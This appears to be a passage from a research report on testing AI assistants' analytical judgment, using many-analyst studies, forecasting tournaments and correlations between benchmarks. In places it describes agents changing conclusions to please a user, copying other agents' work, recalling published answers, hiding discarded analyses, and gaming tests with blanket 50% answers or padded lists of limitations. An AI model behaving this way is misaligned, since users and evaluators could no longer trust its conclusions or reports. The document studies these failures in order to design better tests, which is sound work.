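If human results were random draws from the same range of analyses, 5% of them would have m-values below 0.05. The actual figure was 13.5%, and it rose to 40% among statistically significant results. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. But if AI agents explore a narrower range of methods than people do, as Gao and Xiao found, more human results will look extreme even without selective reporting. An extreme result can also be correct. If most analysts counted temporary workers as immigrants by mistake, the team that left them out could have the best analysis and the lowest m-value.

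### Testing an assistant with repeated runs

These experiments suggest a way to test a research assistant on questions like this one without deciding the answer in advance. A tester can start by giving the assistant the same immigration data and request in thirty separate sessions, asking each time for a conclusion and the probability that it is correct.

A good assistant's confidence in a conclusion is no higher than the share of its runs that reach the most common conclusion. Suppose that in 30 runs on the same question, an assistant concludes 18 times that immigration has no effect on support for social policy and 12 times that it reduces support, always with 90% confidence. The two conclusions can't both be true, so whatever the real effect of immigration, at most 60% of the runs are right and the assistant's confidence is at least 30 percentage points too high.

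The tester can also compare the spread of estimates with that of the human teams, as Alizadeh and colleagues did, but a narrower spread isn't always better. The spread among Gao and Xiao's agents hardly changed when they received written reviews from other AI agents, but it shrank sharply after they saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they copied those reports. A developer could also narrow the spread by training an assistant always to use one standard method, and the assistant would then look reliable without having considered the alternatives.

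To guard against this, testers can check whether each report names the choices its conclusion depends on. In Miao and colleagues' analyses, measures of immigrant stock tended to produce negative results, while measures of flow tended to produce positive ones. An assistant that always uses stock should at least mention that flow might give a different answer. Testers also need to keep the sessions separate, because in Gao and Xiao's trial runs some agents found other agents' work and copied it.

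### Reversing the user's opinion

The tester next writes three versions of the request. In one, the user suspects that immigration reduces support for social spending; in another, the user doubts it; in the third, the user gives no opinion. After each version, the assistant states the probability that immigration reduces this support.

If the answers average 70% for the user who suspects an effect and 45% for the one who doubts it, the user's opinion has moved the conclusion by 25 percentage points without adding any evidence. A good assistant's answers differ no more between the two versions than between repeated runs of one version. The tester should compare the estimates separately from the conclusions, because Claude Code's conclusions changed far more than its estimates.

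As a control, Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposed views still reported effects that differed by 0.008, a gap that could only have come from how the agents analysed the data.

An assistant can pass this test by always answering that the evidence is mixed and the probability is 50%. It can also learn to recognise phrases like "I suspect that", so testers can make the opinion less obvious, for example by mentioning that the charity campaigns for open borders. They should also combine this test with others in which a good assistant has to change its answer.

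### Planting a flawed study

One such test uses two versions of an invented town study. In the sound version, researchers interview the same people before and after newcomers arrive. In the flawed version, they interview whoever lives in the town each time, so people who have moved away drop out. Both versions report the same fall in support for welfare and are equally long and well written. The assistant receives one version along with a set of real studies and has no web access, since a search would reveal that the town study doesn't exist.

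The sound version of the study should raise the assistant's probability that immigration reduces support by clearly more than the flawed version does. If the probability rises from 50% to 65% with the sound study but only to 53% with the flawed one, the assistant has taken the flaw into account. If the probability rises to 65% with both, the assistant has not adjusted for the flaw, even if its report mentions that some residents moved away. Models in the *Tampered ML* experiment made a similar mistake when they identified a planted flaw but still chose the flawed design.

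The comparison matters because a test that only measures whether the assistant notices the flaw is easy to game. An assistant that lists ten possible limitations for every study will usually include the right one. A third version with a harmless defect, such as a misspelled place name, would reveal whether an assistant marks down anything that looks careless.

### Supplying the evidence that should change the conclusion

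Good analysts can say in advance what would change their minds. The tester describes a planned study that will follow the same residents of 200 towns for five years and asks the assistant three questions. How likely is it that immigration reduces support? How likely is the study to find no fall in support if immigration does reduce it? And how likely is that finding if immigration doesn't reduce support?

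Suppose the assistant answers 60%, 20% and 60%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives its new probability if the study finds no fall:

(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.12 ÷ 0.36 = 33%

If the study does find a fall, the same rule gives 75%. The tester then gives the assistant one of the two results and asks again. A good assistant gives a figure close to the one its earlier answers imply. An assistant that becomes more confident whichever result it is given is contradicting itself, because the two results can't both support the same claim.

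In another session, the user repeats an objection more firmly without adding evidence, and the probability should not change. Kim and Khashabi found that models give in to counterarguments more readily when a user makes them, which suggests that many assistants would fail this part.

If the assistant chooses the evidence, it can pick something nobody could supply, such as an experiment that assigns immigrants to countries at random. It can also use its earlier answers to calculate the expected figure without weighing the study. To prevent these problems, the tester should choose the study and, in some runs, supply the result in a new session.

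Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment contains a simple version of this test, because some of Claude Code's plans stated in advance which results would count as support for the hypothesis. When Claude Code was asked for support, 12 of the 20 plans had no such rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs supported the hypothesis, so the lack of a rule in a plan is itself a warning sign.

### Predicting a withheld replication

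The tester can also hold back some data. For example, the survey's organisers could set aside the answers from several countries and choose in advance the question, immigration measure and statistical model they will use to analyse them. The assistant sees the rest of the data and states the probability that the estimate for the withheld countries will be significantly negative. Whether the estimate is significantly negative has a definite answer, unlike the immigration question itself, so testers can score the probability like any other forecast.

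Over many such questions, a good assistant's probabilities match how often the results occur and are higher for the findings that replicate. The second requirement matters because an assistant can easily meet the first without any judgment. About a quarter of the human teams' estimates were significantly negative, so an assistant that always answered 25% could be well calibrated while learning nothing from the data.

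The results must also be unpublished. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some models recalled the published findings of the red card study instead of analysing the data.

An assistant with a perfect score for predicting replications has judged the surveys well, but it may still be wrong about what people think. If a survey's wording leads people to overstate their support for pensions, a replication with the same wording will probably repeat the error.

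### Experts from both sides

In the remaining test, experts rate the assistant's work one step at a time. They could rate how it defined "immigration" and "support", which studies it chose, how it weighted them, how it analysed the data, and whether its conclusion followed. Half the experts should think that immigration erodes support for social policy, and half should doubt it. None should know whether a person or a model did the work.

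Raters should also rate the earlier steps before they see the conclusion. Borjas and Breznau describe a classic experiment in which psychologists each reviewed one of two versions of a study of student activists. The versions differed only in their conclusion. Left-leaning reviewers rated the study significantly higher when it found that the activists had greater well-being.

In a good result, experts who accept the hypothesis and experts who doubt it both rate every step highly, including those who disagree with the conclusion. The tester should report the two groups' averages separately, because one side may be much harder to recruit. If nine experts who doubt the hypothesis rate a step 5 out of 5 and the only one who accepts it gives a 2, the overall average is 4.7, which hides their disagreement.

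An assistant can raise its ratings with polished writing or by keeping every step too vague for raters to object to. Giving all the reports the same plain format helps with the first problem. For the second, experts can rate whether each step is specific enough for another researcher to repeat. They also need room to comment on choices the tester didn't list. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their AI analyses didn't fit their fixed list of analytic choices, and in one example an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

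Miao and colleagues ran part of this test. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields read summaries of 40 analyses without knowing that AI agents had produced them or which view each agent had been given. Three reviewers judged each analysis, and in 31 cases at least two found no major error. Agreement among the reviewers was low (0.30, where 1 is perfect), so a proper test would need more reviewers.

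The reviewers also saw only the analysis each agent chose to report. If they had seen the other 99, they might have noticed that an agent accepted the results it liked and looked for problems in the rest. Testers should therefore give the experts an automatic log of every discarded analysis, so that the assistant can't leave any out.

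## Forecasting questions, where the answer arrives later

Once the outcome of a public event is known, testers can score forecasts of it the same way they score predictions of a withheld replication. Nobody can look up whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire, so a forecaster has to weigh partial and conflicting reports to reach a probability. The outcome doesn't depend on any grader's opinion of the reasoning.

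The psychologist Philip Tetlock used forecasts to test human experts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about the Cold War, which made it unclear what their expertise consisted of. Tetlock collected predictions that could later be checked against events, and the specialists did barely better than chance. Later work identified a small group of people with real skill, whom Tetlock called superforecasters. Harford thinks forecasts can test AI in a similar way, because experts and language models are both good at giving plausible justifications, and the outcome provides evidence about a justification beyond how plausible it sounds.

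### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters answer three questions.

| Question | Outcome | Forecaster A | A's squared error | Forecaster B | B's squared error |
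|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will parliament pass the welfare bill by June? | Yes (1) | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| Will inflation exceed 3% in July? | No (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0 |
| Will the minister resign by August? | No (0) | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.163 | | 0.333 |

Both forecasters were on the correct side of 50% for two questions and the wrong side for one, so counting correct calls would rate them equally. B was exactly right on two questions but still scores worse than A, and worse than someone who answered 50% every time, because of one confident mistake. Exaggerating a probability also worsens the score on average. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60%. A forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.24, while one who says 100% can expect a worse score of 0.40.

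Calibration is narrower and covers only how closely forecast probabilities match how often events happen. Testers usually measure it by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities, finding the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averaging the gaps.

The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones, which an assistant that answers 25% to every question can't do. If half of 100 events happen, forecaster C, who says 50% every time, is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Forecaster D says 70% for every event that happens and 30% for every event that doesn't. D's calibration error is large, at 0.30, but D has a better Brier score of 0.09. Anyone who noticed that D was too cautious could correct for it, whereas C's forecasts contain no information about which events will happen.

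### AI systems against professional forecasters

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a seasonal contest called the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander) reported that people came first and second in the spring 2026 Cup and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot led the summer Cup on 20 August, with people second and third. When that Cup ended in September, AI systems held the top two places. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The exact places shouldn't carry much weight, because luck matters a great deal over fifty questions. Alexander had already called the contest a statistical dead heat after the spring Cup.

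Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, and a team of the ten best bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring comparison. Metaculus picked the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the questions both teams answered. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

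The head-to-head score for each question depends on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% chance and the bots gave it 41%, the bots would score about −20.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
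|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer comparison, on questions from May to August, found a gap of 0.26 points, which is like the difference between giving the outcome 50% and giving it 49.87%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart about 94% of the time. This is a statistical tie, but it doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In the spring, with 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.87 points behind the professionals to 2.37 ahead, so a modest human lead would have been easy to miss. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

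An average near zero can also hide differences on individual questions. The professionals scored higher on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute, has produced similar results. An infallible forecaster would score 100 on its index, and answering 50% every time earns 50. Harford reports 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for an ordinary person and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. Someone would score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to events that all happen and 31.1% to events that never do, much like Forecaster D. In July, the Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

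That comparison is weaker than Metaculus's because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now. The institute adjusts for difficulty but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are anchored to market prices, so they will move whenever the market overreacts to news. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable, since a system that copies a good market price needs little judgment of its own. *Not So Fast* also cites the large margin by which Metaculus's professionals beat the bots, but this doesn't fit the 2026 results.

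Together, these results are good evidence against a general weakness in judgment. Someone forecasting whether a government will fall has to weigh a rumour, an official denial and the record of similar governments, then state how uncertain the result is. Systems built on language models now do this about as well as a team of skilled people. They may still have a narrower weakness on tasks that lack the feedback forecasting provides. Makers of forecasting bots advise one another to test their systems on questions that have already resolved, but METR's task of designing evaluations has no comparable check.

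### Whether highly rated reasoning forecasts better

Graders of a research report usually see only its reasoning, so it would be useful to know whether models whose reasoning graders rate highly are also right more often. Yang and colleagues measured both reasoning quality and accuracy in Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market where people bet on events. Each model received the same news items and current market prices, then gave a probability and a short rationale. The accuracy figures come from 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025 and exclude forecasts made in the last three hours before an event was decided.

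A model judge scored the reasoning behind forecasts on a sample of 100 events. It gave a score from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria: choice of sources, extraction of evidence, synthesis of the evidence, whether the probability followed from the reasoning, and recognition of uncertainty. The table gives the average of the five scores.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Rated reasoning (higher is better) |
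|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 3.88 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 3.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 3.57 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 2.68 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | Not rated |

The reasoning and accuracy rankings agree at the top and bottom but not in the middle, where Gemini is second for reasoning and fourth for accuracy. The rank correlation is 0.7, but with only five models, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this closely about 12% of the time.

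Much of the disagreement may be noise. The Brier scores have margins of error of about ±0.006, so it is uncertain whether Claude or Gemini is more accurate. The reasoning scores of the three middle models are within 0.16 of one another. In a blinded check of 170 forecasts, people's ratings differed from the judge's by less than half a point on average. This suggests the general level of the scores is about right, but the check is too coarse to support a ranking of models this close together.

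Synthesis is the criterion closest to weighing evidence, and ranking the models by it matches their accuracy ranking better than ranking them by the overall average does. The synthesis and accuracy rankings differ only in the order of Claude and Gemini. GPT-5 leads Gemini by 0.95 points on synthesis, while the two tie on extracting evidence. Yang and colleagues infer that once models can find and extract evidence competently, further gains depend mainly on better reasoning. The pattern fits that view, but with five criteria, at least one would probably match the accuracy ranking fairly well by chance.

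The design also left little room for reasoning to affect accuracy. A model that repeated the market price would have come second, ahead of four of the five models in the table. Models given only the prices did slightly worse on average than those also given the news. And 76% of the events were sports, and forecasting those may require different skills from analyzing a dispute about social policy. Forecasts made well in advance are more informative. Several leading models beat the market on these, but traders later overtook them by reacting faster to late news.

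A more direct test would compare forecasts from a single model to see whether those with better-rated rationales are more accurate. This would remove differences between models that affect both scores, such as age and size. It would also show whether a reader can use the quality of an explanation to decide which of an assistant's forecasts to trust.

Metaculus's spring tournament provides newer evidence on whether more reasoning improves forecasts, though not on whether better-rated reasoning does. Wilson compared eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more did better in every pair. With GPT-5.1, the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3 on a scale where 0 is the average participant. The eight comparisons aren't fully independent because they used the same questions. Cooper and colleagues had found that extra reasoning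 barely helped earlier models rate philosophical critiques. The difference between the two findings may come from the tasks or the newer models.

### What forecasting leaves out

A forecaster can be right about what will happen without knowing why. If someone correctly predicts that support for social spending will fall in towns with many newcomers, they get the same score whether immigration caused the fall or a new employer brought in workers and raised local incomes, but the charity's director wanted to know which of these was the cause.

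Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, are closer to open-ended judgment. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast doesn't show that one event causes the other. For example, if the Democrats tend to win when the economy is already bad, their victory can predict a bad economy without contributing to it.

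One proposal is to ask an AI for forecasts under many combinations of conditions, such as the state of the economy before the election, and to repeat each forecast with only the winner changed. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which a computer could work through far more easily than a human forecaster. At least one company tries something like this, although no study has shown how well it works. Someone also has to choose the conditions, much as the immigration teams had to choose which differences between countries to adjust for.

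The institute is testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, so they can observe the effect that a model had to predict. The director cannot rerun a country's history in this way, and the immigration question may never resolve. Many other questions people bring to a research assistant also have no resolution date, such as which of two theories better explains a set of findings.

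Forecasting skill may also fail where the past is a poor guide. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Although one surprise at 5% proves little, repeated errors in the same direction suggest a systematic bias.

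Tournament organisers also choose the questions and write the rules for settling them, so forecasters don't have to decide what to ask. SnyderBench tests that part of judgment, and most models' research questions lost to published ones. The process of forecasting can also be more useful than the resulting probability. Harford points out that a good planning exercise makes experts and decision makers think through possible futures together, and someone who asks a machine for a probability misses that discussion.

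The strongest results also come from specialised systems, not general assistants used in a browser. The winner of the spring bot tournament ran several searches in parallel, used several models and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus entered simpler bots that gave different models the same short prompt, and the best of them finished 18th of 173. Even that prompt supplied some judgment by including the advice that good forecasters favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems, so the gap may be short-lived.

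For choosing an assistant, the simple bots are more useful evidence than the winners, because the simple bots differ mainly in which model they use. GPT-5.1 came first among them in the spring, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and o3. GPT-5.2 finished behind its predecessor and barely ahead of o3, a model from early 2025, but Wilson considers GPT-5.1's lead over the next three too small to call it the best.

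## How far a rank on graded tasks carries over

GPT-5.2 finished behind the older GPT-5.1 in the spring bot tournament, which is somewhat unusual. Models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on others, and this is the best reason to expect a rank on graded deliverables to predict analytical judgment.

### A common factor across benchmarks

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

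Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation among models. The first such sum, or component, accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark counted positively towards it, so it works as a measure of general capability. A second, much smaller component was on the border of statistical significance. Models scored highly on it if they were good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was in the bottom five.

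Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. A single underlying ability may drive all the scores, in which case it would probably improve judgment too. Or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all, in which case judgment will keep up only if they work on it too. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. The second component is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still treats the matter as open.

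As with other benchmarks, models that rank high on one test of professional work tend to rank high on others. *One Capability or Many?* used scores from July 2026 on twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, including GDPval-AA. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and a simple average of the other eleven scores predicted 77% of the variation in an economic benchmark. *ORQA* (2026), which tests professional knowledge with questions and answers, ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as GDPval-AA, with a correlation of 0.92. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) found a weaker average correlation, 0.67, between its own tests for each occupation and GDPval scores in the same occupation.

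These correlations are all between graded tests, and none of the twelve benchmarks measures open-ended judgment. Epoch AI warns that progress over time also inflates the correlations. In *One Capability or Many?*, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor, so a leaderboard that mixes old and new models largely ranks them by age.

### Construction and judgment in company valuations

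*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reporting a correlation between graded professional work and judgment. In the study, 24 AI agents each valued 48 companies by building a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's finances and converts the forecast into a share price. Some of the grading criteria are mechanical, such as whether the balance sheet balances, while others concern judgment, such as whether the agent's assumptions about profits and risk are reasonable.

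A single expert's valuation would be a poor reference answer. In 14 comparisons between professional valuations of the same company, based on the same year's data, no two share prices were within 10% of each other. Lu and colleagues therefore compare some of the agents' assumptions with the range professionals use, and a model judge scores the less numerical criteria.

All 24 agents did worse on the judgment criteria than on the mechanical criteria, with a median gap of 26 percentage points. Senior human analysts met 92.5% of the mechanical criteria and 88.9% of the judgment criteria, a gap of 3.6 points, so the judgment criteria aren't much harder for everyone. Junior analysts had a gap of about 27 points, close to the agents' median.

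The correlation between construction and judgment, calculated from the published pass rates, is 0.90 across all 24 agents but only 0.52 among the 16 with construction pass rates between 79% and 86%. Claude Fable 5 came first on both measures. Below it, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on construction (92% to 86%) but lower on judgment (68% to 73%).

Even the 0.90 may overstate how well graded work predicts judgment elsewhere. Both pass rates come from the same spreadsheets, so a bad run can lower both. Valuing a company is also a narrower task than deciding what the evidence on immigration shows.

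### Why the best models can still change places

A correlation of 0.8 leaves more room for reversals than it seems to. If both scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) and have correlation r, then for two models chosen at random:

chance of the same order on both = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The arcsine is in radians. Unrelated scores give 50%, and a correlation of 0.8 gives about 80%, so one pair in five changes places.

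People rarely have to choose between two random models, however. They usually choose among the leaders, which are much closer together. Let u be the spread (standard deviation) of graded scores within the group under comparison, as a fraction of the spread across all models. Then:

correlation within the group = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If r is 0.8 and u is 0.3, the correlation within the group is 0.24 ÷ √0.4176, or about 0.37. For two models from the group, the chance that the one with the higher graded score also has better judgment falls to about 62%. With three such models, the one with the highest graded score also has the best judgment about 48% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick. The correlation falls because graded scores differ less within the group, while everything else that affects judgment varies as much as before.

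The second formula assumes that judgment rises linearly with the graded score, that models scatter equally around the line at every score, and that models are selected for the group by graded score alone. If the leading developers train heavily for graded tasks, the line may flatten near the top, and the correlation would be even lower. The 62% and 48% figures also depend on scores within the group being roughly normal, which may not be true of a few models at the top of a leaderboard.

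In the valuation results, the middle 16 agents' mechanical scores have about 0.32 times the full spread. With r at 0.90, the formula gives a correlation of 0.55 for these agents, close to the actual 0.52.

### Why noisy grading can look like a split

There is also a danger of seeing a split where none exists. Random errors in either score weaken the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

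Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the graded score has a reliability of 0.9, and the judgment score has a reliability of only 0.3. The observed correlation would then be 0.8 × √0.27, or about 0.42, and even a perfect correlation would appear as only 0.52. A result of 0.42 would therefore not show that graded work has little to do with judgment, since it is low mainly because the judgment score is unreliable.

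On SnyderBench, noise alone could make models rank differently on questions than on designs, because the human graders Hall and Myers recruited didn't consistently agree about questions.

The formula assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the same model judge grades both tasks and is biased toward long answers, wordy models will do well on both, and the observed correlation may be higher than the true one.

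A test's reliability also depends on which models take it. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.9 across all models, and the standard deviation of true ability within the leading group is 0.3 times that of all models. If grading errors are the same size for both, the test's reliability within the leading group is only about 0.45. A test that easily separates old models from new ones can therefore be unreliable for ranking the newest.

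### The eight cases compared

| Case | What graders assessed | Graders | Agreement | Result for models | Same models ranked on deliverables? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional documents | Professionals in the same occupation | 71%, where chance gives 56% | The best 2025 model won or tied 47.6% of comparisons | This is a ranking of deliverables |
| ResearchRubrics | Research reports | A model judge with experts' rubrics | 15–20 points lower after a model expanded the criteria | The best system scored 67.7% | This is a ranking of deliverables |
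| Legal reasoning | Assessments of free-expression cases | Three law students and three model judges | Alpha of 0.09 among students and 0.41 among judges (comprehensiveness) | Students and judges put the three settings in the same order | No, only one model wrote answers |
| METR's design task | Designs for AI evaluations | METR's staff | Unknown | No design was good enough to use | Opus 5.5, but METR's verdicts give no full order |
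| LMCA | Models' ratings of philosophical critiques | Experts, mainly one person | Estimated ceiling of 0.85 | Newer and larger models usually did better | Some of them |
| SnyderBench | Proposals for studies | Language models and PhD candidates | Not consistent on questions | Recent models won on design but mostly lost on questions | Some of them |
| Many-analyst studies | Conclusions from shared data | No grader marked the conclusions | 54 of 89 human conclusions rejected the hypothesis | Requests for support changed some agents' conclusions | No ranking on judgment to compare |
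| Forecasting | Probabilities of future events | The outcome | Not needed | The best bots tied with professionals | A few, as simple bots |

None of the eight cases was designed to test whether a model's rank on deliverables predicts its judgment. SnyderBench comes closest because it scores the same 19 models on two qualities, one much easier to check than the other. LMCA and the comparison of simple forecasting bots also rank several models, so readers can compare their results with a ranking on deliverables.

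In the 2025 results, GDPval graders put Claude Opus 4.1 ahead of GPT-5 and both well ahead of the older GPT-4o. On LMCA, both newer models again did much better than GPT-4o, but GPT-5 had a slightly lower error than Opus 4.1, by less than the margin of error. Three models are far too few to prove anything, but we would expect this pattern if the overall correlation were strong. Neither test settles whether GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 reasons better.

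METR's design task and Epoch AI's trial of six models on its own work mainly show how well models perform rather than how they rank. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the Epoch trial had only 11 tasks, too few to rank models that perform similarly. The legal study and the many-analyst experiments are mostly useful for showing how to measure judgment and what can go wrong.

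### A direct test of prediction

A direct test would give both kinds of task to the same ten leading models, with the same tools and time limits. Choosing models released within about three months of one another would remove most of the effect of release date. The graded tasks would be new professional briefs that no developer has seen. The judgment tasks would be contested empirical questions from several fields, and raters would score parts of judgment separately, such as the choice of question and the weighing of sources. The checks for a single assistant, such as reversing the user's opinion, could provide some of these scores.

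Experts who disagree about each question would compare unlabelled answers two at a time, with every answer in the same plain format. Different people should grade the deliverables, so that one group's preferences don't affect both rankings. At least two raters should judge each pair, so that researchers can estimate how reliable the judgments are.

For a win rate near 50%, the number of comparisons that gives a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points is:

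1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385

If each of the ten models takes part in 385 comparisons against a mixture of the others, the study needs 1,925 pairs of answers, since every comparison involves two models. This is feasible by the standards of GDPval, which used 1,980 comparisons for each model. But 385 is a minimum, and a study needs about 780 comparisons per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. The comparisons also have to cover many different questions, because thirty verdicts on the same two answers are little evidence of how the models would do on another topic.

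With ten models and an observed correlation of 0.37, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.81, no matter how many comparisons raters make or how precisely they score each answer. Researchers could narrow the interval by repeating the study with each new generation of models and combining the correlations found within each one. Five groups of ten would give an interval of about 0.06 to 0.62. Combining the raw scores across generations instead would bring back the effect of release date.

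The researchers should also record each model's score on a general capability index. If the index predicts judgment as well as a research assistant's rank on deliverables does, the rank adds nothing useful for this purpose.

As with SnyderBench's questions, carrying out at least a few of the proposed projects would help. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which reviewers found a language model's research ideas more novel than researchers', but the advantage disappeared when experts carried the ideas out.

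### Whether the gap will last

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite an experiment in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and a computing budget to work on two open problems. The agent started from the same point as two human teams preparing conference papers.

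*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that completed a lot of engineering but made no substantive progress on either of its two problems. The researchers who wrote the human papers gave the agent's papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. That is a failure to weigh evidence and has little to do with coding or layout.

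This is good evidence of a gap in mid-2026, though it covers only two papers and the reviewers knew that an agent had written them. It is much weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because showing growth would take measurements from at least two dates. The other cases give some reason to doubt that the gap is growing. Models' evaluation designs went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline in about a year, and professional forecasters lost almost all of their lead over bots.

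In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main example is mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Patel concedes that progress has been greatest in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, and quotes Toby Ord's view that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions".

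The argument doesn't depend on mathematical skill turning directly into judgment. Patel thinks AI research, unlike mathematics, consists largely of well-scoped problems whose solutions are valuable even without new theory. Persistent models that can connect ideas from neighbouring fields could therefore automate AI research, and the automated researchers would then build models that are good at everything else. As evidence that this has begun, Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks is twice as fast as a year ago, probably mostly because of AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also accepts that models still lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work.

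Both sides therefore expect rapid progress wherever success is easy to score. They disagree about whether that progress is enough to make AI good at open-ended work too. Epoch AI considers it unclear how far reinforcement learning carries over to tasks that are harder to verify. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably didn't train them on, but solving those puzzles is very different from deciding which study to trust.

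The weak point in Patel's argument is that automated researchers can improve a model's judgment by trial and error only if they can tell which trials worked. Expert ratings could supply a score for judgment, as they did for the small model trained on LMCA. But that score would have to stay accurate after developers began training on it, and the rubrics for medical answers did not.
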